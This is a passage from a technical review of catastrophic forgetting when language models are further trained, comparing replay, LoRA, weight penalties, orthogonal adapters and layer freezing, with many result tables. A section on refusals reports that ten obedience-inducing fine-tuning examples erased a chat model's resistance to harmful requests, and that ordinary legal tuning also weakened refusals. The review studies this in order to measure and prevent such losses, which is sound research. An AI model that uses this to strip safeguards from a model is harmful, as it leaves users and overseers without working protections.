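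The results for Reptile alone matter most for training without old data. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, it cut the rise in English loss from 0.70 to 0.20. But the model also learned the new languages less well. Its French loss just after the French phase was 1.78, compared with 1.60 without protection, and its German loss was 2.12, compared with 2.00. The largest model learned French slightly better with Reptile alone than with no protection, but its English loss rose twice as much. When Arabic and Japanese were added to the 1.1-billion-parameter model's sequence, making five languages, the model degraded badly both with Reptile alone and without protection, but much less with replay.

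Training without replay makes sense mainly when the old text is unavailable. The 560-million-parameter model with 50% replay had a lower average final loss than the 1.1-billion-parameter model without replay (2.29 against 2.50), and the two need about the same compute per new token. Curves fitted across all four model sizes suggest that adding 25% replay is a better use of compute than training a larger model, but that a larger model is better than raising replay from 25% to 50%.

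### A chat model after a billion tokens of Chinese

Loss on held-out text is a weak measure of how a model behaves toward users. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, started from Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They continued its pre-training on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, without replay. They also tried several simple remedies, including freezing ten of the model's layers and training only a LoRA adapter.

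| | Original chat model | All weights trained | First ten layers frozen | LoRA, low learning rate | LoRA, ten times higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese answers to Chinese prompts | 1% | 84% | 89% | 29% | 91% |
| Repeated four-token sequences, Chinese prompts | 10% | 55% | 60% | 24% | 62% |
| Toxicity score, Chinese | 0.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Truthfulness score, English | 44.6 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 43.6 | 42.5 |
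| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.6% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 47.1% | 47.4% |

After the training, the model began to repeat itself, and its answers became less truthful and more toxic. Its English truthfulness score fell most of the way back to the 39.0 of Llama-2-7b, the version without chat training. Its MMLU score rose, so a test of knowledge alone would have missed this harm.

The Chinese results are harder to interpret than the drop in English truthfulness. Before the extra training, the chat model answered Chinese prompts in English, so its low toxicity and repetition scores describe English text. Meta's safety training may never have worked well in Chinese, in which case the extra training exposed an existing weakness.

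No remedy both taught the model to answer in Chinese and preserved its old behavior. Freezing the first ten layers made repetition and toxicity slightly worse, and freezing the last ten helped only a little. LoRA at the low learning rate caused much less damage, but the model still answered most Chinese prompts in English. At the higher rate, LoRA did as badly as full training. Another adapter, (IA)³, which only rescales some of the network's internal signals, preserved nearly all of the old behavior because it barely changed the model, which still answered at least 95% of Chinese prompts in English.

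Training on a billion tokens changed the language of the model's answers far more than what it knew. Its score on a set of Chinese exam questions rose from 32.9% to 33.4% with full training, and no remedy raised it above 33.8%.

### Plain LoRA as a baseline

Many developers use LoRA by default and expect it to limit forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares it with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics and finds that LoRA does forget less, but also learns less. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on tests of earlier abilities, while the model with a rank-256 LoRA adapter scored 0.617. After training on prompts and answers about programming, the scores were 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with a rank-64 adapter.

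The adapter's advantage over full training nearly disappeared in mathematics. A rank-256 adapter scored 0.616 after 20 billion tokens, and full training scored 0.613 after 16 billion. The mathematical text was mostly English sentences, so it differed less from the model's earlier training data and caused less forgetting for an adapter to prevent.

We would expect an adapter that learns less to forget less, so *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning at an equal fit to the new task. LoRA still forgot less, so learning less does not fully explain the difference. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. That test used RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, but the result agrees with what Li and Lee found when they raised LoRA's learning rate in a model of seven billion parameters.

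Later experiments have weakened the slogan further. When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. However, they used the same very low learning rate for every method, which may have been a poor choice for LoRA. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA also caused a substantial loss of earlier abilities, and penalizing changes to important weights reduced that loss by about four percentage points. In *CapTrack* (2026), Thede, Winzeck and colleagues varied the adapter's rank in models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Models with higher-rank adapters learned more about law but forgot more of everything else.

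So plain LoRA lets a trainer balance stability against plasticity, mostly through the rank and the learning rate. A new method has to beat LoRA at several settings of both, because a single badly tuned adapter is easy to beat. All these results are for the model with its adapter attached, since removing the adapter would undo the learning along with the forgetting.

### Has the knowledge gone, or only the access to it?

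A model can fail to answer a question even when its weights still contain the answer. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish this failure from a loss of the knowledge itself. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a company city. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people, a step the paper calls Task 0. Task 1 consisted of questions about 20,000 people who were not in the earlier training data.

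Within the first 150 steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. It seems unlikely that so little training could erase facts about 100,000 people. To check, Zheng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model from each stage on half of the Task 0 questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions did not contain the facts in the test, so a correct answer had to come from knowledge that had survived. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the copy from step 150 and to 96% for the copy from the end of Task 1.

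They call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model kept its knowledge but lost "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to this type of question. The weight changes support this, because the first 150 steps mostly changed the weights in the directions that learning Task 0 had used, as if undoing that learning.

The recovery test used old data, so it shows only that the facts were still there. A trainer without that data still has a model that answers wrongly. Zheng and colleagues therefore also looked for replay-free protection, and compared methods that had learned Task 1 to more than 99%:

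| Method | Final accuracy on Task 0 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 11% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13% |
| Gradient projection, best variant | 13% |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 23% |
| Freezing the bottom layers, with early stopping | 44% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 77% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 81% |

Freezing worked best among the methods that used no old data because the lower layers changed most when the model lost access to Task 0, but it still recovered less than half of what the weights contained. Freezing can also reduce performance when the new phase brings new facts. In a test that taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct ten batches of new facts in turn, freezing the bottom three layers throughout lowered the share of successful edits from 62% to 54%. Freezing only the lowest layer, and only after the first batch, raised it to 71%.

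Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that facts a model can no longer recall can sometimes return without any old data. They trained a model on two sets of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall declined slowly without first collapsing.

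A simple memory model explains the pattern. Each fact has an input vector made of a part that all facts share and a part of its own:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i .$$

Here $\mu$ is the shared direction, $e_i$ is specific to the fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the facts have in common. Two different inputs then overlap by about $\alpha$. As in the two-weight model, this overlap determines how far training on one fact moves another. The internal state $h_a$ of an old fact moves at a rate of approximately

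$$\dot{h}_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta},$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error gradient of the new facts. If all the new answers lie in one part of the vocabulary, their errors push the same way, and every old fact shifts together toward that part. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so the shift hides them without erasing them. If the new answers lie all over the vocabulary, the pushes largely cancel.

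The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each of the network's internal states to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, normalization shrinks the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another. At first this helps the model, because its specific associations for the new people are still wrong. Once it has learned the correct associations, the shift weakens those too, so training reverses the shift and the model can recall the old facts again. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the lasting decline.

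Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model with about a billion parameters. When they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned attributes, its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered, as the theory predicts. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. A product's name often hints at the type of manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful for the new facts and training did not undo it. Most useful new text probably resembles the products more than the random people, so recall is unlikely to recover on its own in practice.

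Much of the knowledge was still in the model. Removing the single largest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction had no effect. This repair needs the original weights but no old examples. It also lowered recall of the new facts, but the repaired model recalled more old facts than the unrepaired model did at the same accuracy on new ones. The evidence comes from one pretrained model of modest size, and the two kinds of new facts differed in more than predictability.

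### Weaker instruction-following and refusals

Safety behavior may be fragile because fine-tuning can make an ability inaccessible without erasing it. Zheng and colleagues took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which resisted every request in a standard set of harmful requests, and repeated an earlier experiment by training it on ten examples designed to make it obedient. Its resistance fell to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals then restored its resistance to about 99%. The model had evidently kept its ability to recognize harmful requests, but until it was retrained, its users would have had no working safeguards.

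Ordinary data can have milder effects of the same kind as those ten examples. Thede and colleagues trained seven chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical material. They then tested the models on 28 existing benchmarks that cover knowledge, default behavior and how reliably the models follow instructions. One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on an instruction-following test, relative to its original scores, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

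Averages by model family show losses in several kinds of behavior after fine-tuning on legal instructions and answers:

| Change from the original score | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Length and detail of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Attempting tasks with incomplete information | −17.5% | −54.9% | little change |

Llama models also lost 16.6% on multi-turn conversations, which require keeping track of commitments made in earlier turns. Not all of these changes are faults. A lawyer may prefer short answers, and declining an incomplete request is sometimes right. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application, although their definition of forgetting covers any systematic change that harms behavior.

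Preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, caused far less overall drift than fine-tuning on answers (2.7% against 12.7% under matched conditions). Yet refusals of harmful requests, the behavior that matters most for safety, weakened most clearly under preference optimization. The refusal score fell by 7.1% in Llama models and 1.1% in Qwen models.

The legal subject matter was not the main cause of the losses. Half of the fine-tuning examples were already general, and replacing the legal mixture with a purely general collection did not consistently reduce the losses and made refusal of unsafe requests worse. General instruction data therefore cannot replace replay when the aim is to keep a particular model's behavior, presumably because the new answers reflect the habits of whoever wrote them.

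### Counting forgetting question by question

A model that learns the capital of Peru but forgets how to treat a burn can keep the same average score, even though the gain does not make up for the loss. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how many answers went from right to wrong during training and how many went from wrong to right.

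Some changes are only luck. If a model guesses evenly among $k$ options when it does not know, there is one lucky answer for every $k-1$ wrong ones. With accuracy $a$, the share of lucky answers is $(1-a)/(k-1)$, so the share of questions that should go from right to wrong by chance is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}).$$

On a test with four options per question where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, guessing alone would be expected to move 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, of the questions from right to wrong. If 15% of the questions went from right to wrong, 13% would count as forgetting. This correction assumes that guesses before and after training are independent and that the model does not favor any option. Neither assumption is quite true of real models.

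Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training. The cases closest to continual pre-training are specialized versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. OpenMath2, a version of Llama for mathematics, shows how severe forgetting from fine-tuning can be.

| Share of all test questions | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 60.4% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
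| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | 74.6% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 60.4% | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| OpenMath2, 8B | 54.5% | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Average accuracy can hide forgetting. On logic questions, 9.5% of the 7-billion-parameter coding model's answers went from right to wrong and 9.7% went from wrong to right, so its accuracy barely moved although nearly one answer in five had changed. In the liberal arts, 20.0% of the mathematical Qwen model's answers went from right to wrong and 1.6% went from wrong to right.

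These percentages also look small because they include questions the models couldn't answer to begin with. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) instead divides the losses by the number of answers that were right at the start. Dividing the figures above by the share of questions each model initially got right gives a similar measure. On this measure, the 7-billion-parameter coding model lost about 13% of its correct answers, the mathematical Qwen model 21%, and OpenMath2 more than half.

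Harmon and colleagues describe the forgetting in most current pipelines as low to moderate, well below what many continual-learning experiments report. This doesn't show that unprotected training is safe, because these are finished commercial and research models whose developers were free to mix in general text.

Measured forgetting also depends on the prompt. The coding models showed moderate losses when the prompt included worked examples. With a plain chat prompt and no examples, the losses looked much larger, mainly because the models put their answers inside program code, a milder problem related to domain collapse. Much of the knowledge was still available with worked examples, but an ordinary user would experience the behavior seen with the plain prompt.

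### What must a test battery include?

Fluent text is weak evidence that a model has forgotten nothing. *CFA* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning on medical images. After this training, its accuracy at counting objects in other images fell from 82.5% to 26.9%, but its explanations were as orderly as before. In one case it listed the objects position by position, included one that was not in the image, and confidently reported the wrong total.

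A test battery for forgetting should check the content of each answer against a known correct answer and separate real changes from noise. Most models generate text partly at random, so even an unchanged model gives different answers on two runs. Running the original model twice on the same questions shows how many changes to expect without any training. The battery also needs enough questions to detect small losses. If a model still correctly answers all 300 factual questions that it answered correctly before training, the true rate of loss could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, which would be a large number of facts for a large model.

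The test questions should cover more than the subject of the new data, since the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model lost multilingual ability even though its knowledge scores held steady. They should also test long answers and conversations of several turns, where repetition and forgotten commitments appear, and include both harmful requests the model should refuse and harmless ones it should answer. Thede and colleagues cover most of this with about 19,300 test items, which even a small team can run.

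An evaluator can distinguish hidden knowledge from lost knowledge by asking the same questions in several formats and then briefly retraining a copy of the model on old material that does not contain the answers. Using old data this way does not disqualify the method under test, because only the copy is retrained on it. The evaluation should also run several times during each phase, because Palit and colleagues' model would have looked ruined at one point and largely intact later, with no change in method.

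Finally, the battery needs to measure how much the model learns from new training, which backward transfer leaves out. Otherwise, the (IA)³ adapter would pass nearly every test even though it left Llama-2 answering in English.

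## Can updates avoid the weights that old knowledge relies on?

The two-weight model could learn the second task without getting worse at the first if one of its weights stayed fixed. Methods for real networks try something similar with billions of weights, many of which are used for several subjects at once. Some methods limit changes to important weights or keep each update away from directions that earlier tasks used. Others freeze most of the network and train the rest.

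### Penalties on important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived elastic weight consolidation (EWC) from Bayes' rule. After a network has learned task A from data $D_A$, some weight settings are more probable than others. Training on task B should then look for weights that are probable given both sets of data:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}.$$

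The first term on the right is B's loss with the sign reversed. The second holds everything that matters about A, but it is too complicated to compute. EWC replaces it with a bell curve for each weight, centered on the value $\theta^*_{A,i}$ that the weight had after task A. The result is the importance penalty from the first section, with $F_i$ as the score of weight $i$ and $\delta_i$ as the distance it has moved:

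$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2, \qquad \delta_i = \theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

The score $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It estimates how much the model's answers change when weight $i$ changes slightly, and near a minimum it equals the curvature of the loss. The trainer computes it by averaging squared gradients over a sample of A's training data at the end of the phase. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 images gave a stable estimate on a standard set of small photographs.

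Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. A penalty that treated all weights alike protected the first task but prevented the network from learning the next one properly. Scaling the penalty by each weight's Fisher score let the network learn both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games, with a maximum total score of 10. Ordinary training never scored above 1, because learning each new game erased what the agent had learned from the last. With EWC, the agents could play several games, though not as well as ten networks each trained on a single game.

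To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of a network that had learned a single game. Noise restricted to changes that should have been harmless according to the Fisher matrix did as much damage as noise that was only weaker on the important weights. They concluded that EWC underestimates how much some weights matter.

One likely reason is that the Fisher score describes only the effect of small weight changes. For a yes-or-no question that the model answers with confidence $p$, the score is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at 60% confidence and about 0.01 at 99%. The model's most confident answers therefore add the least to the scores, although a large enough change would break them too. EWC also scores each weight separately, so it misses how weights act together. If an output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other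 by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, but EWC penalizes this as heavily as raising both.

In a large model, missing data is probably a bigger obstacle than the memory that the scores take up, because the trainer needs A's data to compute them. Without a released model's pre-training text, developers cannot directly score the weights for the knowledge they most want to keep. They can use public text instead, but a fact that appears nowhere in the sample gets little protection.

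### Steps that avoid old directions

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which Mehrdad Farajtabar and others introduced in 2020, changes the gradient step and leaves the loss alone. The trainer stores gradients from earlier tasks and turns them into perpendicular directions $v_j$ of length 1. Before each new step, the trainer removes the part of the gradient $g$ that lies along any of these directions:

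$$g' = g - \sum_j (g \cdot v_j)\,v_j .$$

A small step along $g'$ leaves the stored outputs unchanged as long as the old gradients remain accurate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, point out that storing gradients for all previous data is impractical in a model with billions of weights.

Gradient projection memory (GPM), which Gobinda Saha, Isha Garg and Kaushik Roy proposed in 2021, saves space by working one layer at a time. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If an update $\Delta W$ satisfies $\Delta W x = 0$ for every old input, the layer treats those inputs exactly as before. The trainer therefore stores the main directions of the old inputs as the columns of a matrix $M$ and replaces the gradient $G$ with

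$$G' = G\,(I - MM^\top).$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, storing one direction takes 4,096 numbers, or 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Storing a full set of 4,096 directions would take about 34 megabytes, but the layer could not learn if updates had to avoid all of them.

Wang and colleagues' own method, O-LoRA, uses adapters in place of stored gradients. It trains a new LoRA adapter for each task and freezes the earlier ones. In the notation $W + BA$, a penalty pushes the columns of the new adapter's $B_t$ to be perpendicular to those of every earlier adapter:

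$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{i<t} \lVert B_i^\top B_t \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The method assumes that an adapter's columns capture the directions of its task's gradients. If they do, a small update that meets the constraint leaves the old loss unchanged.

The constraint is looser than GPM's because it does not require the new adapter to ignore old inputs. An old prompt still activates the new adapter, and although the adapter's output is perpendicular to what the old adapters add, it can still affect later layers. After training, the trainer can add all the adapters into $W$, so the finished model needs no task identifier, but the trainer must keep the old $B$ matrices to compute the penalty.

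Wang and colleagues tested O-LoRA on T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters. They used a short benchmark of four text-classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic, and a long benchmark of fifteen tasks.

| Average final accuracy, T5-Large | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, no protection | 43.7% | 1.6% |
| EWC | 50.3% | 45.1% |
| New adapter per task, no constraint | 66.4% | 61.2% |
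| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| All tasks together | 80.0% | 76.5% |

The unprotected model's accuracy of 1.6% is far below chance, since many of the fifteen tasks have only two or three possible answers. The model was probably answering old questions with labels from the latest task. If so, much of the forgetting that these methods prevent here is a loss of the answer format rather than of knowledge, like the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues described.

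Starting a new adapter for each task accounts for most of the gain on the long benchmark, and the constraint adds another eight points. In LLaMA-7B, a model nine times as large, new adapters helped only when combined with the constraint. After the same four tasks, a single unprotected adapter scored 46.7%, new adapters without the constraint scored 33.1%, and O-LoRA, which uses both, scored 76.8%. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, training with O-LoRA lowered the model's score from 37.5% to 33.6%, while training the single unprotected adapter lowered it to 23.3%.

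O-LoRA's scores also differ between papers. On the short benchmark, its T5-Large average is 75.8% in the original paper and 71.6% in *ELLA* (Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). On the long benchmark, the figures are 69.6% and 65.3%. Tuning may explain part of the difference. For the fifteen-task sequences, Wang and colleagues set the penalty strength separately for some tasks, with values from 0.02 to 5. A trainer who doesn't know which tasks come next could not choose such values in advance.

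The choice of model and benchmark also changes how methods rank. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) compared methods in Llama-2-7B-Chat on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes summarizing meetings, completing Python code and answering science questions. O-LoRA's average score was only 0.4 points higher than EWC's (42.8 against 42.4), whereas its lead in T5-Large on the short benchmark was 25 points. EWC forgot slightly less than O-LoRA on TRACE, 6.0 points against 7.2.

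### Allowing some overlap

Strict separation has a cost, because two tasks that could share what they learn have to learn it separately. N-LoRA, a 2025 method, replaces perpendicular directions with separate weights. Ideally, no weight changes for more than one task:

$$\Delta W_1[a,b] \cdot \Delta W_2[a,b] = 0 \quad \text{for every row } a \text{ and column } b.$$

A penalty on the sum of the absolute weight changes makes each update sparse, so two updates seldom affect the same weight. The trainer does not directly prevent updates from changing the weights that old knowledge relies on.

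Cao and Wu (2025), in *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning*, instead change how the adapter combines with the original weights. Their method, OLieRA, multiplies each weight by a factor and does not add to it:

$$W \odot \exp(BA) \approx W + W \odot (BA),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If the adapter's entry is 0.1, a weight of 2 becomes 2.21 and a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.011, whereas plain LoRA would add 0.1 to each. Cao and Wu argue that this preserves the structure of the original weights. It reached 79.6% on the short benchmark and 72.6% on the long one, ahead of N-LoRA by 0.8 and 0.2 points.

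It is unclear whether OLieRA gains these points by keeping tasks apart. Its penalty is meant to make the rows of different tasks' factor matrices $\exp(B_iA_i)$ perpendicular, which is impossible because every entry is positive, so the dot product of any two rows is positive too. The penalty must work in some other way, perhaps by limiting the size of the factors.

Das Biswas and colleagues drop the demand for separation. They argue that an orthogonality rule leaves later tasks progressively less room and also blocks useful sharing. Their method, ELLA, adds up the weight changes from all earlier tasks and penalizes a new change according to how much the same weight has already moved:

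$$W_{\text{past}} = \sum_{i<t} \Delta W_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ELLA}} = \lVert \Delta W_t \odot W_{\text{past}} \rVert_F^2 .$$

In a simplified setting they prove that the best update is the unprotected one, $G$, divided entry by entry:

$$\Delta W_t^* = \frac{G}{1 + \lambda E^2}, \qquad E = |W_{\text{past}}| + \varepsilon .$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a weight with $E = 3$ moves a tenth as far as it otherwise would, while a weight with $E = 0.1$ moves 99% as far. A new task can therefore change weights almost freely if they have moved little so far. However, because ELLA measures past movement rather than importance, a weight that was vital to the original model but has hardly moved since gets almost no protection.

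| Average final score | T5-Large: 4 tasks | T5-Large: 15 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B: 4 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B: 15 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B: TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, no protection | 39.3 | 4.2 | 74.9 | 65.9 | 28.2 |
| O-LoRA | 71.6 | 65.3 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 28.5 |
| ELLA | 79.9 | 73.6 | 77.6 | 74.2 | 33.3 |
| One adapter, 2% replay | 73.3 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 73.5 | 33.0 |

ELLA did better than O-LoRA throughout and roughly matched replay in the larger model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama. But Llama also needed much less protection. On the short benchmark, ELLA beat an unprotected adapter by 41 points in T5-Large and by less than 3 in Llama, where O-LoRA did worse than the unprotected adapter. So a method's lead on T5-Large is a poor predictor of how much it would help a model of Llama's size.

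Llama also kept its general abilities after training with ELLA on the four tasks. Its average score on five other benchmarks rose by about 1 point with ELLA, but fell by about 3 with O-LoRA and about 2 with an unprotected adapter. Most of ELLA's gain came from one test of physical common sense.

ELLA's memory use does not grow with the number of tasks because it stores only the sum of past updates. Das Biswas and colleagues report that it uses 4.19 megabytes for T5-Large, against 31.46 for O-LoRA. But 4.19 megabytes is the size of a single 1,024 by 1,024 matrix at four bytes per number, and T5-Large has more than a hundred adapted matrices of that size. A sum for each would take about 600 megabytes. Storing these sums takes less space than storing a separate rank-8 adapter for each task only when there are more than 64 tasks.

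### Leaving most of the model frozen

All these penalties protect what the model learned in earlier phases of the sequence, but many developers care more about keeping the knowledge a released model started with. Owodunni and Kumar (2025) address this case in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*. They add a language to Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B by training on about 1.2 billion tokens of text in that language, without any of the original training data.

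LayRA relies on earlier evidence that the first layers of a multilingual model process text in its original language, the middle layers work largely in English, and the last layers translate back. It therefore freezes the middle layers and trains rank-8 adapters only in the first ten and last two layers, along with the matrices that convert tokens to and from internal states. The table shows results for Llama after training on Swahili, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) and a test of everyday cause and effect (XCOPA).

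| Accuracy | Original model | All weights trained | LoRA in every layer | LayRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, XNLI | 39.2% | 45.5% | 47.7% | 45.3% |
| Hindi, XNLI | 49.0% | 34.2% | 45.3% | 46.8% |
| Swahili, XCOPA | 55.0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 64.6% |
| Spanish, XCOPA | 81.4% | 57.4% | 70.6% | 69.6% |

LayRA avoided most of the damage of full training but still lost 12 points in Spanish. Its advantage over LoRA applied to every layer is small. Averaged over all languages, LoRA was slightly ahead on both tests after training on Swahili, and LayRA was ahead by less than a point after training on Urdu or Galician. Owodunni and Kumar acknowledge that LayRA learns the least of the methods they compared.

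Evidence on which layers to freeze is mixed. Zheng and colleagues reduced forgetting by freezing the bottom layers, which LayRA trains. This may be because their new tasks had the same form as the old ones, while a model trained on a new language has to learn to process its text. Script seems to matter for the same reason. Llama learned and retained the least when trained on Urdu, which is closely related to Hindi but uses a script that Llama's tokenizer splits into many fragments.

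To add a second language, Owodunni and Kumar either continued training or trained a separate model for each language and averaged the weights. Averaging the Swahili and Galician models kept only about a third of the Swahili gain on XCOPA. They tested no sequence longer than two languages. They also added 70% of the weight change from language training to Llama's chat version, teaching it some of the new language without any chat data. This improved XNLI scores in all three languages, but mathematics scores fell in Galician and MMLU scores fell in Galician and Urdu.

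CRAFT leaves every weight frozen and edits the network's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. For a hidden state $h$, the edit is

$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The matrix $R$ defines eight directions. The edit replaces the state's values in those directions with newly learned ones, $Wh + b$, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. It applies only to tokens near the beginning and end of the prompt. Removing it restores the original model, as with LoRA.

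Frozen weights do not prevent forgetting between tasks that share the same edits. In Llama 3.2 1B, one set of edits trained on all eight TRACE tasks in turn forgot 33.1 points, nearly twice as much as an unprotected LoRA adapter. A penalty for changing the model's outputs reduced this to 12.8. CRAFT reaches 2.4 by also letting only similar tasks share edits and keeping some edits private to each task. When a task joins a group, the trainer adds only part of its update, with weight

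$$w = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + k},$$

where $k$ measures how far the task has changed the group's outputs. A task with $k = 1.83$ gets a weight of 0.25.

On TRACE, CRAFT scored 39.5 with Llama 3.2 1B, 3.3 points above the best competing method, and 35.2 with Gemma 2B, 1.5 points above. With Llama-2 7B, its lead was only 0.17 points, which is within the variation between runs. In a fifteen-task sequence, CRAFT's average forgetting was 4.3 points, but its score on Python code completion fell from 42.9 to 19.3 as other tasks joined the same group.

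CRAFT stores prompts from each task, 16 to compare tasks and 64 to train the classifiers that later recognize the task. The classifiers train on these prompts again, but the language model never does. A strict ban on replay or a privacy rule against keeping user text would therefore exclude CRAFT.

| Method | Kept from earlier phases | Needed in training | Largest model in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
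| EWC | Old value and score of each trained weight | Boundary | Llama-2 7B |
| OGD | Gradients | Boundary | Llama 3.2 1B |
| O-LoRA | Earlier adapters | Task identifier | Llama 3.1 8B |
| N-LoRA, OLieRA | Earlier adapters | Task identifier | LLaMA 7B |
| ELLA | Sum of earlier weight changes | Task identifier | Llama 3.1 8B |
| CRAFT | Edits and up to 80 prompts per task | Boundary | Llama-2 7B |
| LayRA | Nothing extra for one added language | Nothing within a phase | Llama 3.1 8B |

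None of these methods needs a task identifier from the user. CRAFT infers the task itself, and its main results assume that 16 test prompts from the same task arrive together. When Hossen and colleagues tested single prompts, CRAFT still identified the task correctly for 510 of 512. O-LoRA and ELLA need task identifiers only to know when to start a new adapter, so knowing the task boundaries would be enough if no task ever returned. LayRA comes closest to being task-free, because its trainer chooses the layers in advance and does nothing special when the data changes.

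### From four tasks to fifteen

*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) compares N-LoRA and OLieRA with replay on T5-Large. The replay buffer holds 2% of the data, made up of the most surprising examples from each task, meaning those to which the model gave the lowest probability. A stronger version also averages the adapter's weights over many training steps.

| Average final accuracy, T5-Large | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
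|---|---|---|
| N-LoRA | 78.8% | 72.4% |
| OLieRA | 79.6% | 72.6% |
| Surprise-based replay | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| Surprise-based replay with averaging | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| All tasks together | 80.0% | 76.3% |

OLieRA scores 2.5 points higher than plain surprise-based replay on the short benchmark but 4.7 points lower on the long one. One explanation is that small errors accumulate despite the restrictions on updates. Each new adapter slightly disturbs old tasks, and the trainer cannot detect or repair this without old data. Replay corrects such errors whenever an old example comes up again.

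The table can't establish that explanation. Hazard and colleagues copied the N-LoRA and OLieRA scores from Cao and Wu instead of rerunning those methods. They ran replay with Cao and Wu's published settings, which did not include a batch size. With the settings in their main comparison, surprise-based replay scored 72.1% on the long benchmark, slightly below both replay-free methods. Changing the settings therefore changed replay's score by 5.2 points, which is more than its lead over OLieRA in the table.

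The short benchmark also has 5,000 training examples per task, while the long one has 1,000, and the long one's added tasks require different skills, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Even training on all tasks together gives a lower score on the long benchmark. Replay scores 77.3%, above that supposed ceiling, so the joint model was probably trained under worse settings. A fair test would rerun every method on the first four, eight and fifteen tasks of one sequence, with the same amount of data per task.

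Hazard and colleagues show that earlier papers underestimated replay. Replay scored only 57.8% on the short benchmark in Wang and colleagues' comparison, while ordinary replay scored 76.9% in Hazard and colleagues' comparison. They attribute such low scores partly to comparisons that gave the task boundaries to competing methods but not to replay. Surprise-based replay needs those boundaries too, because it gives each task an equal share of the buffer.

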